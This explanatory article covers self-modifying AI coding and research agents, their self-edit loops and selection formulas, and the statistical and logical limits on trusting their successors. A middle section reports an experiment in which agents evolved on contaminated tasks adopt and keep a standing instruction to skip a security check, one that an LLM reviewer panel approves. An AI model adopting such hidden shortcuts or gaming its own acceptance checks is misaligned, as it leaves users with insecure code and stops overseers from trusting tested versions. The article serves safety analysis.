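# Self-modifying AI research agents and graduated autonomy

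## What it means for an AI agent to change itself and direct its own research

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop to pursue a goal. It reads files and tool output, chooses an action such as running a command, takes in the result, and continues until a stopping rule ends the run. Engineers call everything around the model (the prompts, tool definitions, memory, and the code that connects them) the harness or scaffolding. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that an agent able to edit files can also edit its own harness, which is the most concrete sense in which an agent rewrites itself. A self-modifying agent makes lasting changes of this kind, and in more ambitious designs it also changes the model's weights or the procedure that trains them. A research agent proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results,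 usually in machine learning.

An agent's ability to change itself is different from its ability to choose what to study, though writers often discuss both as recursive self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, uses the term for AI contributing to its own research and development, with "self" meant only structurally. By that definition, a laboratory already has a recursive process if its model helps people design the next one, even if the model itself never changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly states that the feedback can run through people, agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure without any single program rewriting itself. A narrower definition is more useful for asking how much freedom to give an agent. It requires the agent to improve itself and also to revise and reuse the mechanism that produces its later improvements.

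Self-modification and control over research are separate powers, and an agent can have one without the other. The coding agents described below rewrite their own tools and workflows, but people chose every task they work on and every score they try to raise. Other agents have some say over the research but modify something other than themselves. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes one such system, A-Evolve-Training, whose developers assigned it to improve a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques, used the results to decide what to try next, and modestly raised the model's benchmark scores. People had set the goal, so the system chose its methods but not its research questions. An agent with frozen code could be allowed to choose the questions too, and it still would not need to be self-modifying.

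### The task policy, the learning choices and the update mechanism

The changes an agent makes to itself can differ greatly in scope. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Renmin University of China, distinguishes three things that can change.

The task policy, *h*, is whatever determines how the agent carries out its tasks: the model together with its prompts, memory, skills and tools. The learning choices, *B*, govern how *h* gets revised, and include the training objective, the rules for selecting data and the optimisation procedure. (Pu and colleagues call *B* the inductive bias, a standard term for the preferences that lead a learner to one conclusion over others that fit the data equally well.) The update mechanism, *U*, is the procedure that revises *B*, and it may also revise itself. With *t* counting completed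 cycles of improvement, they write, in slightly simplified form:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

Here *A* is the learning process, *E* is new experience and *F* is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The first line describes ordinary learning under the current choices. In the second line, *U* appears on both sides, which makes the process recursive.

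Pu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a coding agent that keeps submitting patches it has not tested. In every version of the example, people set the objective, the acceptance criteria and the budget.

In the simplest version, the agent notices the habit, drafts a line for its own prompt telling it to run the tests before submitting, tries the new prompt on held-out tasks and keeps it. This changes only *h*. A reminder for a single submission would not count, because it would not persist.

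Suppose instead that the agent edits the prompt that selects past runs as training examples, so that it includes more corrected cases of missed tests. The current *U* proposes one new selection rule from a count of failures and tests it in a trial training run. The edit changes *B* and affects how later policies learn.

The agent may instead revise the procedure it uses to change selection rules. The old procedure adjusted one rule directly from the failure counts, and the new one searches over several candidate rules. To test the new procedure, the agent has to run trial improvement cycles with it and judge the resulting policies, under the same external criteria and total budget. If the new procedure passes, it becomes the new *U*.

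Deeper edits take longer to show their effects. The effect of a new line in a prompt is visible on the next batch of tasks, that of a new selection rule only after a training run, and that of a new way of revising rules only after several cycles. In the example, *U* can change while the objective stays as people set it, so even deep self-modification need not involve the agent choosing its research question.

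The classification depends on what an object does, so the same kind of object can fall under any of the headings. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system that evolves prompts, is a borderline case. Its task prompts belong to *h*, and the "mutation prompts" that rewrite them belong to *B*. The mutation prompts also evolve, but by a fixed rule that is part of the design. Pu and colleagues therefore count Promptbreeder as evolving *B* under a fixed *U*, which does not meet their definition of recursive self-improvement.

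### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known working example, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. In practice nobody can prove this for most changes to a real system. An extra testing tool, for example, might help one model and confuse another. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* instead tests each change by running the new agent on a benchmark.

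The process starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing whole files. Each iteration follows these steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, and agents that already have many working offspring have a worse one, but every agent keeps some chance.
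2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature that it lacks. It then receives this proposal as a programming task and implements it in its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it shows that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents go on to a set of 200.
4. If the new agent compiles and can still edit a codebase, it enters the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

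The last step is more lenient than one might expect. A child need not beat its parent to survive. Its score affects only how often it will itself become a parent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give an explicit formula for a similar selection rule. An agent with score *a* and *n* working children receives the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *m* is the average score of the three best agents so far. An agent scoring exactly *m* with four children has a weight of 0.10. A childless agent scoring 20 percentage points lower has a weight of about 0.12, so the weaker but untried agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

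This tolerance seems to have mattered, because two ancestors of the best agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest version, a bad edit made later progress harder. Gains tapered off early when they kept the original agent as the editor of all the others.

Over 80 iterations, Zhang and colleagues measured a rise in the best score from 20.0% to 50.0% on subsets of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in Python repositories. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits were ones a human engineer might make, such as letting the agent view files by line range, replace text without overwriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which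 the process had never used, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. This is decent evidence that the harness itself improved and did not merely adapt to the quirks of one model.

In the notation above, the agent's code is *h* when it solves a benchmark task. The same code also writes the next version of itself, so improving *h* somewhat improves how later changes get made. This argument depends on self-modification being a coding task, like the benchmark, so it would not carry over to an agent that evolved to write better poetry.

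### What SICA and Hyperagents add

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system built at about the same time that uses a greedier rule, in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. SICA ranks agents by a score that gives half the weight to benchmark performance and a quarter each to cost and running time, with a penalty for running past five minutes. Over 15 self-edits, which cost roughly $7,000 in total, its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% at iteration 14, and ended at 51%.

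The score did not rise steadily, falling from 44% at iteration 12 to 27% at iteration 13. On 50 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the difference between the last two versions could easily be noise, but the overall rise is far too large to be chance. Robeyns and colleagues also note that the five-minute limit held down the early scores and that much of the initial improvement came from faster file editing, so some of the gain needs discounting.

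Changes to SICA's harness hardly helped on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying reasoning model already did well alone. The agent was quite competent at carrying out edits but weaker at choosing which ones to try. Robeyns and colleagues report that it struggled to propose modifications that were both novel and feasible, and that a poor early idea tended to lead to variations on the same theme.

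Hyperagents addresses the reliance on coding. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-designed step turns logs into instructions for the next edit, and the agent cannot change that step. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies agents, in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite both. Its initial instruction is little more than permission to modify any part of the codebase. Pu and colleagues cite Hyperagents as an example of explicitly revising the improvement procedure itself.

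Over five runs, the median score of the best agents in Hyperagents rose from 0.0 to 0.710 at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper, and from 0.060 to 0.372 at designing reward functions for a simulated robot. The 0.0 overstates the progress, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the differences from Hyperagents were not statistically significant. This suggests that an editable meta agent matched the human tailoring.

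The more telling experiment tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good grader for Olympiad mathematics, a new field for them. The median gain was 0.630, against 0.0 for the original meta agent. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. The benefit therefore came from the procedure for making changes, which by then included, among other things, a record of scores across versions and a memory of which changes had gone wrong.

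But when the meta agents could keep evolving for 200 iterations, those with the earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, again not a significant difference. The earlier experience gave the agents a head start but did not clearly improve their final performance. The Hyperagents paper states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how promising whole lineages of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools while working on a problem. In the three systems described earlier, people limited what the agent could change.

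| System | What the agent could rewrite | What people held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, including tools, prompts and workflow | The model, the benchmarks, the archive and parent-selection rules, the step that produces edit instructions |
| SICA | Its own code, including sub-agents and the program that monitors its runs | The model's weights, the scoring formula, the rule that the best agent edits next |
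| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, parent selection |

The last system can modify more than the first, but none of the three can modify its evaluator, partly so that agents cannot game their own tests. None of them trained a new model.

### Autonomy, capability and reliability

These systems also show why three properties of an agent are worth distinguishing. Capability is what an agent can do in tests, at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently it does what people require of it in actual use. Autonomy is how much it is allowed to do without a person's approval.

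A benchmark score measures capability, so two agents can have the same score even if one is more predictable. If one agent solves the same half of the tasks every time and another has an even chance of solving each task, both will score 50% on average. A user can learn which tasks to trust the first agent with, but can never fully trust the second.

Autonomy differs from capability because people grant it. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine solved only a fifth of its tasks, but it was allowed to rewrite its whole codebase, with an automatic rule for whether to keep the result. Zhang and colleagues could allow this because the agent ran in a sandbox under strict time limits. If they had let it edit a company's live software, an equally capable agent would have needed much tighter control.

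Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by who or what validates a change: a person who reviews each one, an automatic signal whose outcomes people audit, or the system alone. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey belong to the middle group. Others divide autonomy into more levels.

### How far real systems have gone

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, and that several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code. They also find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This second finding is good evidence about published systems but weaker evidence about what happens inside companies, because laboratories do not report systematically on how much of their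 research AI directs or how much ideas from AI have contributed to better models. The figures they occasionally give for AI-led work are self-reported.

In their review, Chen and colleagues identify setting the research direction as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. They split it into two problems, deciding what deserves evaluation and then checking whether a result is any good. Checking gets easier where a test suite or a proof checker exists, but better checkers do not solve the first problem.

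Experts disagree about whether full recursive self-improvement is near. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He points out that programs have refined themselves from feedback for decades, in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. The hard part is doing the research needed to build a stronger successor without relying on human experts. To do that, he argues, a system would have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

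*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes a more technical case for doubt. It uses a classification that reserves "strong" recursive self-improvement for systems that get better at improving, and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached it. Most loops level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sustained improvement requires a system to hold a sufficiently complete description of itself, which current language models lack. This last step is a hypothesis about architecture, and they say it does not follow from their theorems alone. Much of the evidence for levelling off comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current models would do in the same loops.

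Conitzer wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) that today's systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently for long periods, and that these abilities together make recursive self-improvement seem plausible. He adds that companies are starting to pursue it, and that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes.

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as closing the loop. Bentley's objection is strong against a single system that does everything, including hardware, but much weaker against a laboratory where people and agents share the work and the agents' share keeps growing. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, expects something like the second case, with people handing over responsibility gradually and perhaps no model that anyone could identify as the last one built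 by humans. If she is right, people will have to decide which tasks to hand over, and on what evidence, well before anyone settles whether the loop has closed.

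## Why safety evidence about one version may not cover the next

Suppose a company tests a coding agent, finds that it follows the company's security rules, and lets it work unattended. The agent is allowed to edit its own prompts and tools, and after a month it has accepted forty edits. The test results are still true of the version the company tested, but that version is no longer running. How well they predict the new version's behavior depends on what changed and on who or what checked the changes.

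The worry rests on four premises:

1. Approval of an agent rests on evidence about a particular version of it.
2. An accepted self-modification replaces that version with another.
3. The new version can inherit faults from the old one, including faults that the tests missed.
4. The modification may reach the mechanism that tests and accepts later modifications.

Together, these points imply that approval of the original agent does not by itself justify relying on its successors. A successor may well be safer than the version it replaces, but knowing this requires fresh evidence.

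One objection is that people already manage ordinary software updates and retraining, which do all of this too. It is right about some of the premises.

### What ordinary updates already do

Safety evidence goes out of date whenever a product changes, whoever changes it. Qi and colleagues (2024) put GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B through one round of fine-tuning on harmless data and tested them on the same 330 prohibited requests before and after. They report that harmful compliance rose, although the researchers had changed the models and no agent had modified itself.

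Regulators of medical software know a slower version of this problem. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Feng, Emerson and Simon on "bio-creep", the gradual decline of a medical prediction model over successive updates. A common rule allows an update if the new version is at most slightly worse than the one it replaces. If the permitted drop is one percentage point, ten updates could each pass and together lower performance by ten points.

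Tests written for one version of an agent can also miss changes in the next. Pu and colleagues cite TeSearch, a method for finding better test suites for agents. On a small open coding agent, the tests already in the repository rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour. The suites that TeSearch found rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that did not change behaviour. Many of the changes that the old tests missed may have been harmless, but a person relying on those tests would not have known about them.

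The first two premises are true of self-modifying agents and also of nearly everything else. The third is more interesting because, although all software carries old bugs forward, a bug in a spreadsheet does not normally affect how the next spreadsheet is written. The classic exception is the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. One inserted a backdoor into a target program, such as the login program. The other reinserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself. Someone could inspect the compiler's source code, find nothing wrong, rebuild the compiler from it, and still get a compromised compiler.

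Thompson's example suggests that whether a fault carries over to the next version depends on whether the faulty program helps build that version. Few ordinary programs help build their own replacements, but a self-modifying agent always does.

The difference is clearest in the fourth premise. Developers also revise their test suites, and sometimes weaken them, but the release under test does not usually choose how to test the next one. In a deeply self-modifying system, the same program may write the change, undergo the test, and supply part of the procedure that decides what happens next. Pu and colleagues conclude that once a revised update mechanism *U* selects the successors, any guarantee that people established under the old *U* needs checking again.

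Few published systems fully fit this premise. The Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents fit it only in part, because they cannot modify their evaluators.

Even allowing for the objection, self-modification differs from ordinary updates in that the tested version writes its own successor and may change the checks. It can also produce new versions faster. A team that ships one release a month takes over eight years to reach its hundredth, while the Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 iterations in one experiment. The boundary is not sharp, however. Roesner and Kohno (2026) note in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that the coding agent Claude Code writes much of the code for its later versions, with people reviewing it. As developers rely more on such tools, some ordinary updates will resemble self-modification, and the objection will then be a reason to worry about both.

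### Three levels of claim

The claim that an agent is still safe after a change can mean several things, which need different evidence. Pu and colleagues distinguish claims about a single update, about successors, and about the update mechanism.

Suppose the company's coding agent adds a line to its own prompt. Testing the agent with and without the line, under stated conditions, can support the claim that this single update did not break a security rule.

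To support a claim that a later version still follows the rule after inheriting the line and changing in other ways, someone has to check that the line is still present and in use, then test the rule again in that version. The original comparison is not enough, because the line may interact with a tool or a memory that did not exist when the comparison was made.

Now suppose the agent revises its procedure for making changes. Evidence that the revised procedure's updates still respect the rule has to include an actual revision, use of the revised procedure in later cycles, and tests of the updates it produces. Showing that the revised procedure preserves the rule better than the old one also requires running both from the same starting agent with the same resources.

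Researchers rarely collect this last kind of evidence, even about performance. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% included evaluation tasks that had not been used to select changes, and 22% evaluated two or more runs of the whole loop. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier procedure with a later one from identical starting points on a matched budget. Most of the evidence concerned the final product, which may be excellent by chance or without any improvement in the process that produced it.

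Those figures measure capability. Pu and colleagues find that studies of reused improvement mechanisms focus more on performance gains than on whether constraints survived, so there is probably even less direct evidence about the safety of the mechanisms themselves.

### A fault that outlasted its cause

Roesner and Kohno tested whether faults pass from one version of an agent to the next. They started with an uncompromised copy of Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025. They let it evolve for five generations on contaminated tasks, which an agent could pass only by leaving out a routine security check. They did not plant the fault in the agent's code or model, so it could enter only through the feedback from which the agent learned.

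In both runs, the meta agent wrote a standing instruction for the task agent to leave out the check. The researchers then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary programming tasks, three times each, where the shortcut was unnecessary and nothing hinted at it. In each run, all 30 solutions were insecure. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the same tasks produced no insecure solutions.

In the next step, which bears most directly on inheritance, the researchers let one contaminated agent evolve for five more generations on other material.

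| Material for further evolution | Insecure solutions afterwards |
|---|---|
| The contaminated tasks again | 29 of 30 |
| The clean version of the tasks | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark, with a relevant task added | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks built specifically to penalise this fault | 0 of 30 |

Removing the bad tasks did not remove what the agent had learned from them, probably because the insecure instruction never lowered its score on ordinary tasks, where code works just as well without the security check. Selection by score acts only against faults that lower the score. Even the added security task had little effect, because the agent passed it about half the time without following the bad instruction.

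SICA also picked up the fault, and its panel of three reviewers, each a language model with a different prompt, approved the change. Evolving SICA on the specially built tasks made its output safe but left a milder, conditional form of the instruction in place. The Darwin Gödel Machine picked up the fault only after the researchers altered an internal prompt that had steered the agent towards general improvements and away from fixes for particular tasks. In that altered system, 8 of 30 solutions were still insecure after the attempted clean-up.

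This experiment shows that a later version can inherit an unnoticed fault, but not how often this would happen by accident. Roesner and Kohno tried several kinds of fault and concentrated on the one that worked best. Every task in their contaminated set pushed the agent in the same direction, and they leave open whether a few bad tasks among many good ones would have the same effect. They also followed only one contaminated agent per system through further evolution.

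This evidence also concerns successors, not the update mechanism, as Pu and colleagues point out. The instruction that changed in Hyperagents belonged to the task agent. Nobody has shown that the procedure for making later changes became worse. Showing that would require comparing it with the original procedure from matched starting states. The third premise is therefore supported by a clear demonstration, while the fourth rests mainly on what such systems can edit.

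### How small risks add up

Even if each change is quite safe, a long series of them may not be. Suppose each accepted change has a 1% chance of breaking a requirement the original agent met. The chance of at least one break in 100 changes is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a run as short as SICA's 15 self-edits, it would be about 14%.

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured this rate for a real agent. To keep the chance of a break over 100 changes below 5%, the risk per change would have to be about 0.05%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is that low would take roughly 5,800 consecutive changes, none of which causes a break. That is far more changes than any of the systems described so far has made.

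The calculation assumes that each change carries a 1% risk regardless of how the earlier ones turned out. Without that assumption, a 1% risk per change is compatible with anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of at least one break over 100 changes. For instance, suppose that one agent design in ten has a weakness that gives every change a 10% chance of breaking the requirement, while changes to the other nine never break it. The average risk per change is still 1%, but the chance of a break over 100 changes is only about 10%.

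In real agents, the risks from successive changes may not be independent, so the total could be lower or higher than 63%. If the same model writes every change, its mistakes are likely to cluster in some agents and be absent from others, which lowers the total. But if an early change weakens the checks on later ones, as the fourth premise describes, the risk per change rises over time and 63% could be too low.

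Repair matters as well. Let *b* be the chance that a change breaks an intact requirement and *r* the chance that a change restores a broken one. After *n* changes, the chance that the current version is broken is

*b* / (*b* + *r*) × (1 − (1 − *b* − *r*)ⁿ)

With *b* at 1% and *n* at 100, this gives:

| Chance that a change repairs a broken requirement | Chance that version 100 is broken |
|---|---|
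| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

Repair can therefore greatly reduce the chance that the latest version is broken, but the chance that some version along the way was broken stays at 63%. The state of the latest version matters more if a broken version would only write clumsy code for a week, but the 63% matters more if it could leak customer data, because a later repair can't undo the leak.

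The repair rate also depends on the fault. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, it was apparently close to zero under clean tasks and became high only when the researchers wrote tests for the fault they already knew about. Ordinary bugs annoy users and get reported, so their repair rate is a poor estimate for faults that nobody notices.

One response to this arithmetic is to demand proof for each change, aiming to reduce its risk to zero. The other is to accept some risk but limit the total.

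### Proof and the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the purest version of the demand for proof. The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its own program, its hardware, its environment and its utility function, which measures how well things are going. One part of the program searches for proofs. Before any rewrite, even of the proof searcher itself, the machine has to prove a theorem of roughly this form:

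expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of carrying on with the current program

The right-hand side includes what the current program would gain by searching longer and perhaps finding a better rewrite. A change that would help a little now but block a much larger improvement later therefore fails the condition. This is far stricter than requiring a higher benchmark score, because the machine must account for everything that follows from the change.

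If the axioms are true and the proofs correct, errors cannot compound across versions, because each change is accepted only once it is proved to meet the condition. The theorem can still be about expected utility in an uncertain world. Wu and colleagues emphasise that formal reasoning can cope with chance, and that the difficulty is that nobody knows how to write down a good enough model of a complex learning system and then find the proof.

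In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can correctly sort every possible modification into improvements and non-improvements. A machine can still prove that some particular changes are good, but a proof-based system will have to pass over some good changes that it cannot prove are good.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own logic

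A further problem arises when the proposed change is itself a reasoner. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that is considering a rewrite of its own source code. It would need assurance that any theorem it proves after the rewrite will be true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that getting this assurance is not trivial, even if the new version reasons by the same rules the machine already relies on.

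Let *T* be the formal theory in which an agent proves things, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions behind the theorem:

- If *T* proves *P*, then *T* also proves □*P*.
- *T* proves that □(*P* → *Q*) and □*P* together imply □*Q*.
- *T* proves that □*P* implies □□*P*.

The theory must also be able to express reflective sentences, which refer to their own provability. Any theory with a reasonable amount of arithmetic meets these conditions. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

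In the proof, we assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P* and construct a sentence *S* equivalent to □*S* → *P*, which means "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".

1. By construction, *T* proves *S* → (□*S* → *P*).
2. The first two conditions turn this into □*S* → (□□*S* → □*P*).
3. The third condition supplies □*S* → □□*S*, so *T* proves □*S* → □*P*.
4. With the assumption that □*P* → *P*, it follows that □*S* → *P*.
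5. But □*S* → *P* is just what *S* amounts to, so *T* has proved *S*, and by the first condition it proves □*S*.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give *P*.

The sentence □*P* → *P* expresses trust in the theory *T*, because it means that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this sentence only when it can also prove *P*. If *T* proved it for every *P*, *T* would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

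Suppose an agent A acts only when it can prove in *T* that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor B that follows the same rule with the same theory. To approve B, A must conclude that whatever B does will be safe. A knows that B will act only when *T* proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is in fact safe, A also needs □(safe) → safe for every action B might take. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. B would usually be worth building because it would think of things A has not, and those are the cases A cannot approve.

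Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. A tiling agent is one whose standards for acting allow it to build another agent with the same standards, and so on without end, like identical tiles covering a floor.

In 2015, Fallenstein and Soares called the wider aim Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains it as trusting one's future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals, even though one can't predict exactly what it will do. Whether a rational agent would keep its goals in the first place is a separate question. Standard Bayesian decision theory helps little here because it assumes an agent that already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and so would have nothing to learn from a cleverer successor's reasoning.

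### Partial solutions

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Suppose *T*₁ is a theory *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ extends *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent using *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. This works, but each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and after 100 changes the agent uses *T*₀, which leaves no weaker theory in the sequence for another successor.

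*Paradoxes of rational agency* reports two constructions from earlier research that avoid the decline. Each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. These results show that such sequences exist for idealised agents. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as agents that stop searching once they find an option that is good enough.

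Another possibility is to give up on the proof and have agents trust their successors without a reason. This leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Today's agent reasons that it need not press the button because tomorrow's agent will. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and so does every agent after it, so the button never gets pressed even though none of them contradicts itself.

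One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form reflective sentences, and it proposes two replacements that avoid this. For belief, even the very weak assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction makes an agent's theory inconsistent. The assumption is □*P* → *P* with a contradiction in the place of *P*, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves the contradiction. A consistent logic for reflective agents is a useful starting point, but it does not yet give a real agent a procedure for checking its successor.

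The most practical solution avoids the need for the first agent to trust the second. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers forbidding the second agent to act and using it only to prove theorems. The first agent can check each proof line by line and then act on its own authority. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

The Löbian obstacle rules out one shortcut, in which an agent vouches once for its own way of reasoning and thereby for every successor that shares it. It does not show that successors are dangerous, and it does not apply to an outside verifier that uses a stronger theory than the agent's. It also does not prevent proofs of narrow properties. Somebody can prove that a program never writes to a certain folder without settling whether all its reasoning is sound. Pu and colleagues mention a system, SEVerA, that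 checks candidate agent programs against explicit contracts of this general sort.

Today's self-modifying agents do not act on proofs anyway. For them the more relevant question is how to use test scores, which are noisy.

### Testing each change with PACE

Many systems keep a change if it raises the score on a small set of test questions. Some bad changes will pass by luck, and more will pass if an agent tries hundreds of changes on the same questions. The human version is p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses on one dataset and report whatever looks significant.

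*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. The old and new versions attempt the same questions, and the test counts only those that exactly one version gets right. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance that it is the one that got any such question right is at most one half.

The test then works like a series of bets, with a starting stake of *E* = 1 and half the current stake wagered on the new version each time. A win multiplies *E* by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The system accepts the change if *E* reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

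The threshold comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair or unfavourable game, a player who starts with a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A change that brings no improvement therefore has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. This holds even though the test checks the evidence after every question and can stop at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

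ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, that revised their own prompts for school mathematics and science questions. In one setting, no substantial improvement was available. The usual rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain when tested on a larger set of fresh questions. The weakest model's score fell by 4.9 percentage points under that rule. PACE accepted almost no changes, and scores stayed at the starting level. In another setting, the proposals included one large improvement. PACE accepted only that change and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule.

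PACE's caution can make it miss some improvement when real gains are small. With a milder improvement worth about 18 points, PACE captured 14 points on average and the usual rule captured all 18, though 17% of the changes that the usual rule accepted were harmful. These experiments were small, with five runs per condition and models much weaker than current ones. The mathematics does not depend on the size of the model, but it is not yet known how many good changes PACE would miss in a large coding agent.

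PACE slows the compounding of errors but does not cap it because, as ZayxShawn makes clear, the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. An agent that tests 100 useless changes could accept up to five of them on average. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be over 99%.

### An error budget for an unlimited series

Statistical Gödel Machines, or SGM, the framework of Wu and colleagues, does have a ceiling. It fixes a total error budget δ for the agent's whole life and gives each test a share of it. One of their schedules gives the *k*-th test the share

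αₖ = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

With δ at 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a useless change, the second 0.83%, and so on. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. This is because 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), so each term in the sum cancels part of the one before. After *n* tests, the total is 5% × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)).

The last column below shows what this would mean for a test that bets half its stake each time, as PACE does, but accepts only when the stake reaches 1/αₖ.

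| Test | Permitted error | Budget spent so far | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 4.995% | 42 |

The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most the sum of the shares, so it stays below 5%. Unlike the 63% calculation, this does not assume that errors on different changes are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. Failed tests also use up budget, and an agent that restarted its count after a crash would lose the guarantee.

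The required evidence grows slowly for a change that wins every comparison, but real improvements are seldom so clear. Wu and colleagues consider a new version that wins 55% of the informative comparisons, with at most 512 available. They calculate that a test at the 5% level detects this improvement 28.7% of the time. At the level permitted for the tenth test, the detection rate falls to 4.6%, and no test using the same data could exceed 14.6%.

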